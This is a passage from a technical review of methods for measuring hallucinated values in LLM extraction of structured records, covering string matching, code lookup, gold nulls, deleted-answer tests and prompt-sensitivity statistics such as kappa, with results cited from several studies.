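Unit conversion produces values that the source supports but a text search won't find. For example, a note with "0.3 g" supports "300 mg". Price and colleagues converted strengths to megapascals and lengths to millimetres or micrometres. They also simplified numbers, turning "≥1%" into 1% and a range of "1–5%" into its mean, 3%, which doesn't appear in the article. They kept the values as reported too, so anyone can check the extraction separately from the conversion. Without the reported values, a mistake in the conversion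 code would be hard to distinguish from a value the model invented.

Names vary even more. The cold-spray records contained 19 different strings for powder of one grade of stainless steel, 316L. The titanium alloy Ti-6Al-4V also appears as Ti64, Grade 5 titanium and, commonly in China, TC4. Grade 23 Ti-6Al-4V is a different material with stricter limits on impurities. A score based on shared characters gets both cases wrong, because "TC4" shares few characters with "Ti-6Al-4V" and "Grade 23 Ti-6Al-4V" contains the full name. Someone who knows the field has to write a list of equivalent names.

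Ferguson and colleagues write their standard for each field into the schema. For instance, an amount may differ by up to 0.1%, and a language model judges whether two pieces of free text mean the same thing. The model can make mistakes, but the rules are explicit and another team can apply them.

### String match with the source

The easiest test is to search the source for each returned value. It needs no human labels, so an evaluator can run it on every record. In *SEER*, Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) used it to measure hallucination in a task where the correct output is always a literal quotation. They gave 14 open-weight models transcripts of real speech, either single sentences or five-sentence passages, and asked for the words that express emotion. After lowercasing the text and removing punctuation, they counted a returned span as hallucinated if it did not occur exactly in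 the transcript.

The study used two kinds of prompt. With "Retrieve" prompts, the model returned only the emotional spans. On single sentences, 16.3% of the spans from Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion weights) did not occur in the transcript, compared with 15.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.3% for Llama 3.2 3B. The Qwen models had the lowest rates, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference. With "Highlight" prompts, the model copied out the whole text and put markers around the emotional parts, and no model's rate exceeded 5%.

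Sampath and colleagues first screened the models on simple made-up sentences and, for each format, tested only those that could follow it. Only models with at least 14 billion weights passed the Highlight screening, so the three models with the worst Retrieve rates never took the Highlight test. The difference between the formats may come from the models, the prompts or both, so the comparison does not show that highlighting prevents hallucination.

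*SEER* also reports errors that string matching misses. In the five-sentence passages, models marked emotional words in up to half of the sentences that human annotators considered neutral. Because the models copied these words exactly, the hallucination rate did not include them. String matching would also miss the error if a model read a patient record and entered metoprolol's 50 mg as the dose of aspirin.

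Searching the source for an extracted value is also unreliable for short values and fixed categories. A given two-digit number will occur by chance in most long documents. For the smoker field in the running example, a naive search for "no" succeeds because the note contains the word "normal". One remedy is to have the model return a supporting quotation with each value and to search for the quotation instead. Chance matches are then less likely, but someone still has to check that the quotation supports the value.

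Quotations rarely match the source character for character, so many evaluators accept approximate matches, and the measured hallucination rate depends on how much similarity they require. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) compares the evidence that a language model quoted from climate papers with the text that a parser recovered from the PDFs. When a match required 80% similarity, 7.7% of the evidence was unmatched, and when it required 70%, 6.1% was. Excluding evidence that interpreted tables and figures reduced these rates to 1.4% and 0.6%. Most of the apparent hallucinations were therefore descriptions of tables or figures, which a text search could not be expected to find even if they were accurate.

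A tolerant threshold can accept wrong values when the strings are short. "75 mg" and "15 mg" share four of their five characters, which a common measure scores as 80% similar, so a threshold of 80% would accept a fivefold dose error. A strict threshold can remove correct values. In *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026), the software deleted any value whose evidence it could not match to the source. An inspection of 60 reviews found that this check had removed many correct values, typically because the information was spread over several sentences or needed slight rewording.

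### Lookup in a closed vocabulary

When a field must contain a code from an official list, a program can check whether the code exists. Born and colleagues, whose results on malformed codes came up earlier, used this test on 68 hospital discharge summaries, the test portion of a set of 272. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to link medical terms in the summaries to SNOMED CT codes, and each model did so in four settings:

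- In the Oracle Span setting, the prompt listed the terms and their exact positions, and the model only had to supply the codes.
- In the End-to-End setting, the model had to find the terms, count the characters to give their positions, and supply the codes.
- In the Mention setting, it gave each term's wording and which occurrence it meant, such as the third "hypertension", so it did not have to count characters.
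- In the retrieval setting, the model first listed the terms. A search then found the five SNOMED CT concepts whose names were closest in meaning to each term, and the model chose one of them.

The hallucination rate is the share of returned codes that do not exist in the March 2025 US edition. Born and colleagues calculate it twice, first over all returned codes and then counting each distinct code once. Each cell below gives the two rates in that order.

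| Setting | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle Span | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.6% / 34.5% | 19.3% / 52.5% |
| End-to-End | 12.2% / 19.5% | 13.6% / 42.2% | 18.8% / 55.0% |
| Mention | 13.6% / 28.3% | 10.9% / 24.9% | 17.8% / 34.5% |
| Retrieval | 0% / 0% | 0.003% / 0.02% | 0.003% / 0.02% |

Without retrieval, 11% to 19% of all returned codes did not exist, as did 19% to 55% of distinct codes. The paper's introduction gives 20–55% as the share of "generated codes", but in its tables that range applies to distinct codes. The two rates differ because models repeat real codes far more often than invented ones. If a model returned ten real codes nine times each and ten invented codes once each, 10% of its output would be invented, but half of its distinct codes would be. The share of all returned codes is the relevant rate for estimating how many entries in a database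 are wrong.

Born and colleagues conclude that giving the models the exact terms made hallucination worse. The rates over all codes are higher in the Oracle Span setting than in the Mention setting for all three models, but by at most 2.7 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 did no worse in Oracle Span than in End-to-End. The prompts also differed. The Oracle Span prompt required one code for every listed term, and neither it nor the Mention prompt offered a way to decline, while the End-to-End prompt told the model to enter nine zeros if it was uncertain. Pressure to supply a code may therefore explain part of the difference. The nine zeros also complicate the measurement, because a literal reading of the definition would count them as a non-existent code and so score declining to guess as a hallucination.

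Retrieval nearly eliminated non-existent codes, as one would expect when the model chooses from a list of real ones, but accuracy was lower than in the Mention setting. For GPT-5.2, precision fell from 72% to 16% and recall from 45% to 23%. For Claude Opus 4.6, precision fell from 68% to 20% and recall from 55% to 25%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, precision fell from 72% to 20% and recall from 32% to 25%. If the right concept is not among the five candidates, the model can only choose a wrong one or decline, and a wrong choice still passes the lookup because it is a real code.

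By another of the paper's measures, however, retrieval did better than the Mention setting for every model, for instance 14.6% against 9.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. This measure computes the overlap between the characters in the text that the model and the answer key assign to each concept, then averages over concepts. When Born and colleagues gave partial credit for concepts with similar meanings, retrieval's score rose by about 30 points, so many of its wrong codes were close in meaning to the correct ones.

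Born and colleagues have a commercial interest that matters more for some of these numbers than for others. They work for emtelligent, which sells a medical coding engine, and they used that engine to re-annotate the summaries, with Claude Haiku 4.5 filtering out 13% of its suggestions. The engine then scored an F1 of about 90% on a test based partly on its own annotations, which they acknowledge is not a fair comparison. The other models' precision and recall also depend on these annotations. The hallucination rates depend on them much less, because a code's existence can be checked in SNOMED CT.

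The lookup misses real codes with the wrong meaning, which were more common than invented ones. In the Oracle Span setting, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right code for 45% of the terms, a non-existent code for 14%, and a real code that differed from the answer key for the remaining 41%. This last share was 56% for GPT-5.2 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Depending on the model, there were between two and four of these codes for every invented one. Some may be defensible alternatives that the key did not accept.

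The test also raises false alarms. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with a code from LOINC, a different vocabulary for laboratory tests, and occasionally that code was right for the term. Models also returned real codes from national and company extensions of SNOMED CT, such as the British one, which a US hospital may be unable to use. An evaluator needs to decide in advance which list and edition count as the reference.

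### Comparison with a gold null

A gold record is the correct record, usually prepared by humans, and a gold null is a field marked as empty in that record. Any value the model returns for a gold null counts as invented. This test measures the fill rate directly and, unlike string match, catches values the model copied from the wrong place. In the case with 400 fields, it finds all 18 invented values.

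Somil and colleagues provide the most recent measurements of this kind, from September 2026. Each model read every prescription three times, which gave about 11,215 absent fields per model. They also recorded how often a model attempted values that were hard to read but that a human annotator had deciphered.

| Model | Absent fields filled | Hard-to-read values attempted | Fabricated entries per reading |
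|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 7.4% | 77.8% | 2.95 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.7% | 75.8% | 2.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.1% | 80.6% | 3.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.7% | 80.1% | 3.69 |

The two models that filled the most absent fields also attempted more of the difficult ones than the other two did. With only four models, this may be a coincidence, but it would also follow if some models answer more readily than others. A fill rate without a measure of omissions would favour a model that leaves everything blank. The ranking of the models also depends on the measure. GPT-5.6 filled the fewest absent fields, but Muse Spark 1.2 had the fewest fabricated entries, a count that includes wrong ingredients.

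These rates come from images of handwriting, so they probably do not carry over to typed notes. They do not carry over to other handwriting either. Gemini 3.1 Pro filled 17% of the empty fields on the prescriptions but only 7% on the medical forms in *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026), the lowest rate of any model in that test. Differences in the documents or the schemas could explain the gap.

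The test depends on the gold nulls being right. If the annotator overlooked a dose on page 40 and the model found it, the model's correct answer counts as an invention. Models can also use a field differently from annotators. The cold-spray schema had free-text fields for details that fitted nowhere else, and people usually left them empty. o4-mini often filled them with summaries of information it had already entered in other fields. A comparison with gold nulls would count these summaries as invented, even if everything in them was true and came from the article.

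It also misses inventions that replace a stated value, such as the six in the worked case, because the gold value for those fields is not null. String match finds these six wrong values because they occur nowhere in the text. Adding them to the 18 filled absent fields gives all 24 inventions.

Preparing gold records is slow; Price and colleagues needed an average of 91 minutes per article. Reviewing the model's output is faster. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (2026) takes this approach and reports separate acceptance rates for returned values and empty fields. Overall, 96.4% of 4,440 returned values and 96.8% of 2,886 empty fields were acceptable, but the rates varied widely by field type. Only 69.8% of empty date fields were acceptable, and for tables the low rate was among returned values, at 71.2%.

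Users can judge from such figures how far to trust a value or a blank, but they cannot work out the fill rate. In the worked case, 102 of the 112 blanks (91%) are right, but this does not show that the model filled 15% of the absent fields. To calculate the fill rate, reviewers would have to record, for each rejected value, whether the text stated a different value or none.

### Inputs from which the answer is missing

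An evaluator doesn't need gold records when the input lacks the answer, because any value the model returns is then invented and a few lines of code can count such values. Usman proposes two scores based on inputs of this kind, which are the posts without replies and tickets without transcripts described in the previous section. The coerced fabrication rate is the share of outputs with invented values when the form doesn't allow blanks, and the escape utilization rate is the share without invented values when it does. GPT-5.5 scores 100% on both, meaning that it invented values in every output when blanks weren't allowed and in none when they were.

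A model can get a low coerced fabrication rate by ignoring the required format. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% because it answered in prose instead of filling in the form, and a program that expects JSON would have failed on all 40 of its answers. Usman therefore reports format violations separately. The benchmark also includes control inputs that contain the answer, because a model that always declined would otherwise get a perfect score. When the support tickets came with a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled every required field correctly.

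An evaluator can delete the answer from real documents instead of writing new inputs. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) does this for question-answering systems that search a collection of texts before replying. For each of three datasets, the experimenters removed the passages that supported the answers to 400 questions. With a conventional search method, the system refused to answer 76.7% of the questions on average and gave a wrong answer to 12.8%. With a method that searches for explicit combinations of words, it refused 82.8% and got 8.3% wrong.

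The remaining answers, about 10% and 9%, were correct even though the supporting passages had been removed. The paper calls this "gold leak" and does not count it as hallucination. In extraction, most of it should count. If the model recalled the answer from training, the value is as unsupported as the 81 mg in the running example, even if it is correct. If another passage still contained the answer, the value is supported and the deletion was incomplete. Searching the remaining text for the answer usually distinguishes the two cases. If the model recalled all the leaked answers, the rates of unsupported answers would be about 23% and 17%, roughly double the published hallucination rates.

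To run this test on extraction, a hospital could take 200 notes from which the model extracted the right dose, delete the dose, and run the same prompt again. The original notes serve as the control. Every mention of the dose has to be deleted, because discharge summaries often repeat information. Deletion may also leave traces not found in notes that never included a dose, such as a sentence that breaks off after "aspirin", and these could make the gap easier or harder for the model to detect.

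The result is a fill rate for one field. It does not measure omissions, misreadings, or how often real notes lack a dose, and the hospital has to estimate that frequency from a sample. If the model fills 15% of blanks and 10,000 notes have three blank fields each, like the note in the running example, the database will contain about 4,500 invented values.

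## How rewording a prompt changes the extracted record

The estimate of 4,500 invented values assumes that the hospital keeps the prompt it used to measure the fill rate. If someone rewords the prompt, the model may invent more values, fewer, or the same number in different notes. In the running example, one wording produced a "no" for smoker and a dose of 81 mg, and the other produced neither.

### What can vary while the task stays the same

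Prompts can differ in at least four ways and still ask for the same record:

| What varies | One prompt | Another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing | "Record whether the patient smokes" | "What is the patient's smoking status?" |
| Layout | an empty JSON template | a numbered list of questions |
| Order of fields or examples | drug before dose | dose before drug |
| Label names | "drug" | "medication" |

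Interest in these differences grew out of benchmarking. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) cite a 2023 paper by Sclar and colleagues as one of the early reports that the form of a prompt can substantially change a model's score. They also describe how labelling the answer options "(1)" instead of "A:" reversed the ranking of four open-weight models on a set of science questions.

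The order of fields could matter because each value influences the ones after it. If the dose comes first, the model has to generate it before writing any drug name.

Some changes that look cosmetic alter the task. Renaming a field from "smoker" to "tobacco_use" brings in people who chew tobacco, so a model that then answers differently may be following the prompt correctly. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) compared five output formats for marking names in a sentence, using eight open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On two standard test sets, average F1 was between 90.8 and 91.9 for four of the formats but 53.9 for the fifth, which required the character position of every name. Counting characters is an extra task, so the gap of 37 to 38 points is weak evidence of sensitivity to layout. The gap of about one point among the other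 four formats is better evidence, although the models had been fine-tuned for the task, and a prompt-tuned model may be less stable.

Label names probably matter less when a model has many training examples. In *Type-Aware Decomposed Framework for Few-Shot Named Entity Recognition* (2023), which trains models on only a few examples, replacing a label with a synonym made little difference to F1, but meaningless labels such as "label 1", or misleading ones such as "person" for places, lowered it considerably. When Zhan and colleagues replaced the labels for people, places and organisations with single letters, average F1 changed by less than 0.2 points, probably because their models could learn what each letter meant from about 14,000 training sentences. A prompt-tuned model has only the prompt to go on, so the name of a field is part of its instructions.

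### Measuring agreement and spread

One way to measure sensitivity is to compare the records that two prompts produce. If prompts A and B fill the same field in $N$ notes, with values $a_i$ and $b_i$ for note $i$, the agreement rate is

$$p_o = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = b_i]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two values match and 0 if they differ.

This rate is high whenever one answer dominates. If most notes are silent about smoking, two prompts will agree on most of them even if their "yes" answers fall on unrelated notes. Cohen's kappa, a measure that researchers often use to compare human annotators, corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

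$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_{c} p_A(c)\, p_B(c)$$

Here $p_A(c)$ is the share of notes for which prompt A gives the answer $c$, and $p_B(c)$ is the same share for prompt B. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two prompts produce these answers for 100 notes:

| | Prompt B: yes | Prompt B: not documented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
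| Prompt A: yes | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Prompt A: not documented | 6 | 80 | 86 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

The two prompts agree on 88 of the 100 notes. Chance agreement is 0.14² + 0.86² = 0.76, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.50. Kappa is lower than the agreement rate because both prompts gave "yes" for only eight of the 20 notes where at least one did. If the 88 matching answers had been split evenly between "yes" and "no", the agreement rate would be the same but kappa would be 0.76.

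Kappa becomes unreliable when an answer is very rare. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026) had two people label 100 neurology notes. For overactive reflexes, the two agreed on 94% of the notes, yet kappa was −0.02. One person had marked a single note, and the other had marked five other notes. With so few cases, changing one label could have changed kappa substantially.

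Some fields hold a set of values, such as all the reasons for an admission. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets $A$ and $B$ as

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one prompt returns heart failure and kidney injury, and another returns only heart failure, the index is 1/2.

The alternative is to compare scores across prompt variants. Choi's measure, introduced earlier, is the standard deviation of these scores. The range, $\max_k M(\theta, I_k) - \min_k M(\theta, I_k)$, shows how much an unlucky choice of prompt could lower the score. It tends to grow as more prompts are tried, so ranges from 3 prompts and from 12 are not comparable. Both measures require gold records, unlike agreement rates, kappa and the Jaccard index.

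A stable score can hide large changes in the records. Suppose that 60 of 100 notes contain a dose. With prompt A, the model returns the right dose for 54 of these, omits six, and invents a dose for eight of the 40 notes without one. With prompt B, it makes the same number of errors of each kind. Precision is 0.87, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.89 for both prompts, so the standard deviation and range of each score across the prompts are zero. But if the errors fall on different notes, the two databases differ in 28 of the 100 records, 12 because of omissions and 16 because of invented doses.

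More generally, if only one answer is right for each field, two prompts can disagree only where at least one of them leads to an error. With error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$, the disagreement rate $d$ must satisfy

$$|e_A - e_B| \le d \le e_A + e_B$$

In the example, both error rates are 14%, so the disagreement rate could be anything from 0% to 28%. By the same inequality, if two prompts disagree on 12% of fields, their average error rate must be at least 6%. A hospital can calculate this minimum without any gold records.

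Benchmark scores alone give a poor idea of how reproducible a database is. *POSIX* (2024), which proposes a separate index of prompt sensitivity, noted that announcements of widely used models often contained no sensitivity analysis.

### Three prompts for the same discharge summaries

Murin applied several of these measures to the US hospital discharge summaries mentioned earlier. Prompt A describes the task in prose, prompt B tells the model to look for evidence on each field before assigning a value, and prompt C is a questionnaire. The 17 three-answer fields include acute kidney injury, living alone and a palliative care consultation. Another field gives the main reason for admission, chosen from 47 categories. Murin ran all three prompts on the same 1,500 notes with both the small GPT-5.4 nano and the full-size GPT-5.4. Neither model used a reasoning mode.

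| Agreement between prompts | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Median kappa, three answers | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Median kappa after merging "no" with "not documented" | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Same main reason for admission | 68–74% | 88–89% |

The medians cover every pair of prompts and the 16 of 17 fields with at least ten "yes" answers. The small model's figures for the main reason come from a larger sample of 6,500 notes.

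When there were three possible answers, the larger model was no more consistent than the small one. Its kappa for the typical field was 2 points lower (95% confidence interval from 8 points lower to about 4 points higher).

Murin then relabelled "no" and "not documented" as a single answer, without running the model again. On the 6,500 notes, this reduced the number of disagreements between prompts from 24,523 to 7,688. So 68.6% of the original disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", that is, over whether a note denied something or never mentioned it. Another 29.4% were between "yes" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were direct contradictions between "yes" and "no".

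Murin acknowledges that merging two categories can never reduce the raw agreement rate, so some improvement was guaranteed. The size of the improvement is still informative, because one of the three possible confusions accounts for more than two thirds of the disagreements.

### When the wording turns silence into "no"

When one prompt produces "no" and another produces "not documented" for the same note, at least one record is wrong. Either the model invented the "no", or it missed an answer that the note contains. Murin's larger sample has 16,835 such disagreements. Nobody labelled the notes by hand, so the study cannot show how many involve an invented "no".

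All three prompts contain a rule for this situation, such as "Silence is not negation" in Prompt C. The rule may have helped, but the answers were still inconsistent.

The development of prompt C is more direct evidence that wording matters. With an early version, the model sometimes answered "no" for cognitive impairment where the other prompts led to "not documented". Murin gave the full-size model examples of such disagreements and had it rewrite the prompt. After two rounds, the targeted disagreements had fallen from 547 to 75 on a set of 150 notes. The final version includes an instruction to use "no" sparingly and a warning that a clear mental state at discharge does not rule out a long-standing impairment. The notes and the schema had not changed, so the new wording is the obvious explanation for the drop.

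This also means the published kappas come from prompts that Murin had already adjusted to agree with one another. Three people who wrote their prompts independently would probably see more disagreement.

However, the prompts do not always give the same rules, so wording does not explain every difference. For a patient with acute delirium but no dementia, prompts A and C require "no" for cognitive impairment, while prompt B allows either "no" or "not documented". If a note mentions a "palliative approach" without a consultation, prompt B requires "no", while the other two specify only that the mention does not count. In such cases, the model could follow every prompt correctly and still return different records.

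A field for mental status at discharge shows the same problem with a different default. The prompts agreed on over 95% of notes, but when prompt B produced "not documented", prompt C often produced "intact". A researcher would read "intact" as a clinician's finding, although the note may contain no assessment.

A larger model does not reliably fix this. Kappa was 39.7 points lower with the full-size model than with the small one for acute kidney injury, and 38.2 points lower for palliative care consultations. After "no" and "not documented" were merged, the full-size model did better on both fields, by 6.1 and 9.2 points. It was more consistent in identifying patients with a kidney injury, but less consistent in choosing between "no" and "not documented" for the rest. Murin at one point attributes the confusion on these fields to the small model, but merging the two answers helped the full-size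 model more, which suggests the opposite. For cognitive impairment, the full-size model was 42.1 points better even with all three answers kept separate.

Changing the model affected these fields more than rewording the prompt did. When both models used the same prompt, the median kappa between them was only 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the prompt. It rose to about 0.7 after the merger, so much of this disagreement was also about how to record information that the source text didn't state.

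### Choosing between overlapping categories

The main reason for admission has no "not documented" option, so it is sensitive in a different way. Rewording the prompt changed the recorded reason on about three in ten notes with the small model, compared with the one in eight reported earlier for the full-size model. Switching models with the same prompt changed it on 46% to 48% of notes.

The changes in individual records also shifted the totals across patients. With the small model, the category for symptoms that remained unexplained after tests appeared in 15.5% of records under prompt C, 9.3% under prompt A and 5.1% under prompt B. A hospital counting such admissions would get about three times as many with prompt C as with prompt B.

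Disagreements were most common for catch-all categories and least common for conditions with clear diagnostic criteria, such as diabetic ketoacidosis. Other fields followed a similar pattern. Different prompts produced the same answer for more than 96% of notes when extracting whether a patient could manage daily activities independently, but for only 70% to 84% when extracting the patient's general condition at discharge. These rates include agreement by chance.

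None of this measures correctness, because three prompts can lead to the same wrong answer. If each note has one right main reason, the inequality above implies an average error rate of at least 6% for the full-size model and at least 13% to 16% for the small one. The real rates could be much higher, or lower if the categories overlap so much that two answers are defensible. Murin also compared some fields with billing codes. For acute kidney injury, kappa between the extracted answers and the codes was 0.77 to 0.78, which is encouraging, but hospitals assign codes for payment and sometimes miss conditions that the notes describe.

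Murin also attributes all the disagreement to the prompts and models because the temperature was zero. But the Thinking Machines experiment showed that repeated runs of one prompt can differ even at that setting. Murin reports no repeated runs, so an unknown share of the disagreement may be server noise. That noise is unlikely to explain the systematic differences, such as the threefold gap in unexplained symptoms.

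The study covers three prompts, two models from one company and one hospital's notes. Its findings apply to prompt-tuned models, and Murin expects fine-tuning to reduce the sensitivity to prompt wording.

### A small test that found little sensitivity

Hier and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion with GPT-5.2. The model's main task was to decide which of 17 groups of symptoms and signs, such as weakness or tremor, appeared in notes on patients with multiple sclerosis. They repeated this task on ten notes with longer and shorter versions of the rules and definitions, and at three temperatures. They scored the results by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each group.

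| Setting | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Long rules | 0.590 |
| Short rules | 0.609 |
| Long definitions | 0.601 |
| Short definitions | 0.633 |
| Temperature 0 | 0.590 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.638 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.609 |

They describe the differences as modest and find no strong dependence on one wording, but warn that the test was small, with only ten notes. Spasticity appears in about 5 to 15 of every 100 notes, depending on who labels them, so a sample of ten may contain one case or none. A single answer can then change the F1 for that group drastically. Changing the temperature moved the score by as much as changing the wording, so the test cannot distinguish an effect of wording from random variation. The same model scored 0.801 on all 100 notes, far above any result on the ten.

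The paper reports only aggregate scores for this test, which could stay level while individual records changed. The schema may also have made the results less sensitive to wording, because it recorded each group only as present or absent. The model never had to distinguish a group the text said was absent from one it didn't mention. In Murin's data, the full-size model's outputs agreed much better across prompts once that distinction was removed, so the two studies are compatible.

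*Towards Robust Universal Information Extraction* (2025) introduces RUIE-Bench, which uses language models to generate realistic perturbations for several extraction tasks. Both LLM-based systems and others performed significantly worse on the perturbed data. This result covers perturbed test data in general, so it does not show how much performance would drop if only the instruction changed.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

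Hua and colleagues argue that researchers have exaggerated prompt sensitivity because their scoring methods are too rigid. If one prompt produces "aspirin" and another produces "acetylsalicylic acid", a scorer that accepts only an exact match will mark one wrong, so the score changes with the prompt even though both answers name the same drug.

One study tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on six question-answering benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional scorer compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options, not the answer it would have written. In the alternative method, the model wrote an answer and a second language model judged whether it matched the correct one.

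Under conventional scoring, the accuracy of Gemma 2 (9 billion weights) on the science questions mentioned earlier ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of four open-weight models also became more stable, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

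On mathematics problems, the conventional scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, and its rank correlations were 0.96, the same as those of the language-model judge. This suggests that extracted records could also be compared without a language model, by first normalising units, spelling and known synonyms.

The objection applies less to Murin's results. Every answer in the fields discussed above came from a closed list, and the study compared answers with each other rather than with an answer key. "No" and "not documented" differ in meaning, not just in spelling.

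The human annotations in *Flaw or Artifact?* also show that accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. Annotators judged one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues present these results as evidence of stability, and their statistic for agreement beyond chance is high, at 0.81. But rewording the prompt changed whether the answer was correct for 27% of the questions. The share of questions with changed answers could be higher, since a model can replace one wrong answer with another.

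That 27% is not directly comparable with Murin's one note in eight, because a question counts as unstable if its answer deviates under just one of 12 templates, whereas Murin compared prompts in pairs.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tests whether models recognise named entities such as methods, books and conferences, using four prompt templates whose differences in wording should not affect the score. A judge checks each response for at least one specific true fact that the model could not have guessed. Across 136 names and 36 models, any two templates led to the same verdict in 90% to 91% of cases. The disagreements were concentrated among names that the models barely recognised.

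Both findings come from tasks other than extraction, but they support the view that rigid scoring inflates the differences between prompts and that some differences remain when the scoring improves. The remaining differences seem to occur mainly where the model gives its top answers nearly equal probabilities. This fits the mechanism described earlier, in which a small change in those probabilities changes which answer ranks first.

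### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An error that appears with every wording of a prompt needs a different remedy from one that appears with only some wordings. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) separates the two with a framework called prompt multiplicity. Prompt multiplicity occurs when several prompts give similar accuracy but different answers to individual questions.

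Their first measure, ambiguity, is the share of $n$ questions for which at least two prompts lead to different answers:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_{i,j} \mathbb{1}\left[G(p^i(x_k)) \ne G(p^j(x_k))\right]$$

Here $G(p^i(x_k))$ is the model's answer to question $x_k$ with prompt $p^i$. Ganesh and colleagues' second measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer to a single question. They treat an answer as consistent if this probability is at least 0.8.

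Imagine running ten prompts on the aspirin note, which never mentions smoking. Counting pairs of different prompts gives these results for the smoker field:

| Answers from ten prompts | Self-consistency | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 10 "not documented" | 1 | consistently correct |
| 10 "no" | 1 | consistent error |
| 8 "no", 2 "not documented" | 0.64 | randomness |
| 2 "no", 8 "not documented" | 0.64 | randomness |

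The last row counts as randomness even if the hospital's own prompt is one of the eight that produced the right answer. A minor edit to that prompt could change the answer to "no", so the correct record is partly due to luck.

Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 models on eight benchmarks of factual knowledge. On the medical questions in Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both had an accuracy of about 35%, which varied by less than half a percentage point between prompts. The two models look equally reliable by accuracy, but ambiguity, the share of answers affected by rewording, was 61% for the Llama 2 model and 31% for the Llama 3 model.

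The type of error also depended on the questions. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, most errors were consistent. Random errors were much more common on Med-HALT, as one would expect if the models were guessing.

These percentages should not be applied to current extraction systems, because the models date from 2024 or earlier and the questions test what a model has learned, whereas extraction requires it to find information in a note. The Med-HALT prompts differed only in the order of the answer options. The study also selected answers by comparing the probabilities of the options, a method that Hua and colleagues found to exaggerate sensitivity. The distinction between consistent and inconsistent errors does not depend on these details.

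Prompt sensitivity matters for anyone who uses uncertainty to find hallucinations. Ganesh and colleagues examined four detection methods based on signals such as the probability of the answer. On TruthfulQA, all four scores differed between consistent and inconsistent answers, but none differed significantly between right and wrong ones. On Med-HALT, three of the four also distinguished right from wrong answers.

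Retrieval can add a source of inconsistency. In one study, when a search engine supplied passages from Wikipedia, the models made fewer errors overall, but some errors that had appeared under every wording of a question now appeared under only some. Rewording a question sometimes changed which document the search returned. The same could happen with a long contract if the software uses the prompt's wording to select passages, because a reworded prompt could lead the model to fill the record from different text.

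A hospital can find many inconsistent invented values by running two or three differently worded prompts and sending every disagreement to a reviewer. This would catch the "no" for smoker in the running example, since the model returned "not documented" under the reworded prompt, but it would miss an invented 81 mg that the model returns under every wording. Such consistent errors are plausible when the value comes from a strong association learned in training, because rewording the prompt doesn't remove that association.

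## Instructions and few-shot examples

If a model returns the same invented value of 81 mg however the prompt is worded, the developer has to change the prompt's content. The new prompt can permit an empty answer, define the fields more precisely or include solved examples.

### Permission to leave a field empty

*Depth and Autonomy* (2025), a paper on language models in social science, isolates the effect of giving a model an explicit way to decline. The study asked a model to list evidence where there was none. When the prompt requested 0 to 10 items, the model invented an average of 5.3 over 50 runs, although zero was within the range. When it requested 1 to 10, the average was 7.4. Adding an explicit phrase for declining reduced these averages to 0 and 0.16. With the 1-to-10 prompt, one run listed eight items and the other 49 listed none.

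The schema can also include the permission, as a null or "insufficient evidence" value. Usman tested the permission in the instruction and in the schema, using the social media posts described earlier. The instruction told the model not to infer how people felt and to say when there was no reaction data. The table shows the share of outputs with an invented reaction. The first two columns are based on 40 trials per model, and the last on 10.

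| Model | All fields required | Blanks allowed | All fields required, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 98% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 used the blanks but ignored the instruction, while Phi-4 did the reverse. Phi-4 put null in fields that did not permit it, so a strict schema check would have rejected its correct answers. In an earlier version of the task, the same instruction cut inventions in prose from 39% to 4%. A team that tests its instruction in a chat window and then adds a strict schema may therefore lose this protection against inventions without noticing.

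Allowing blanks can also increase fabrication. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the form that didn't allow blanks, but it filled in the version that did and invented a reaction in 58% of trials. Allowing blanks made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

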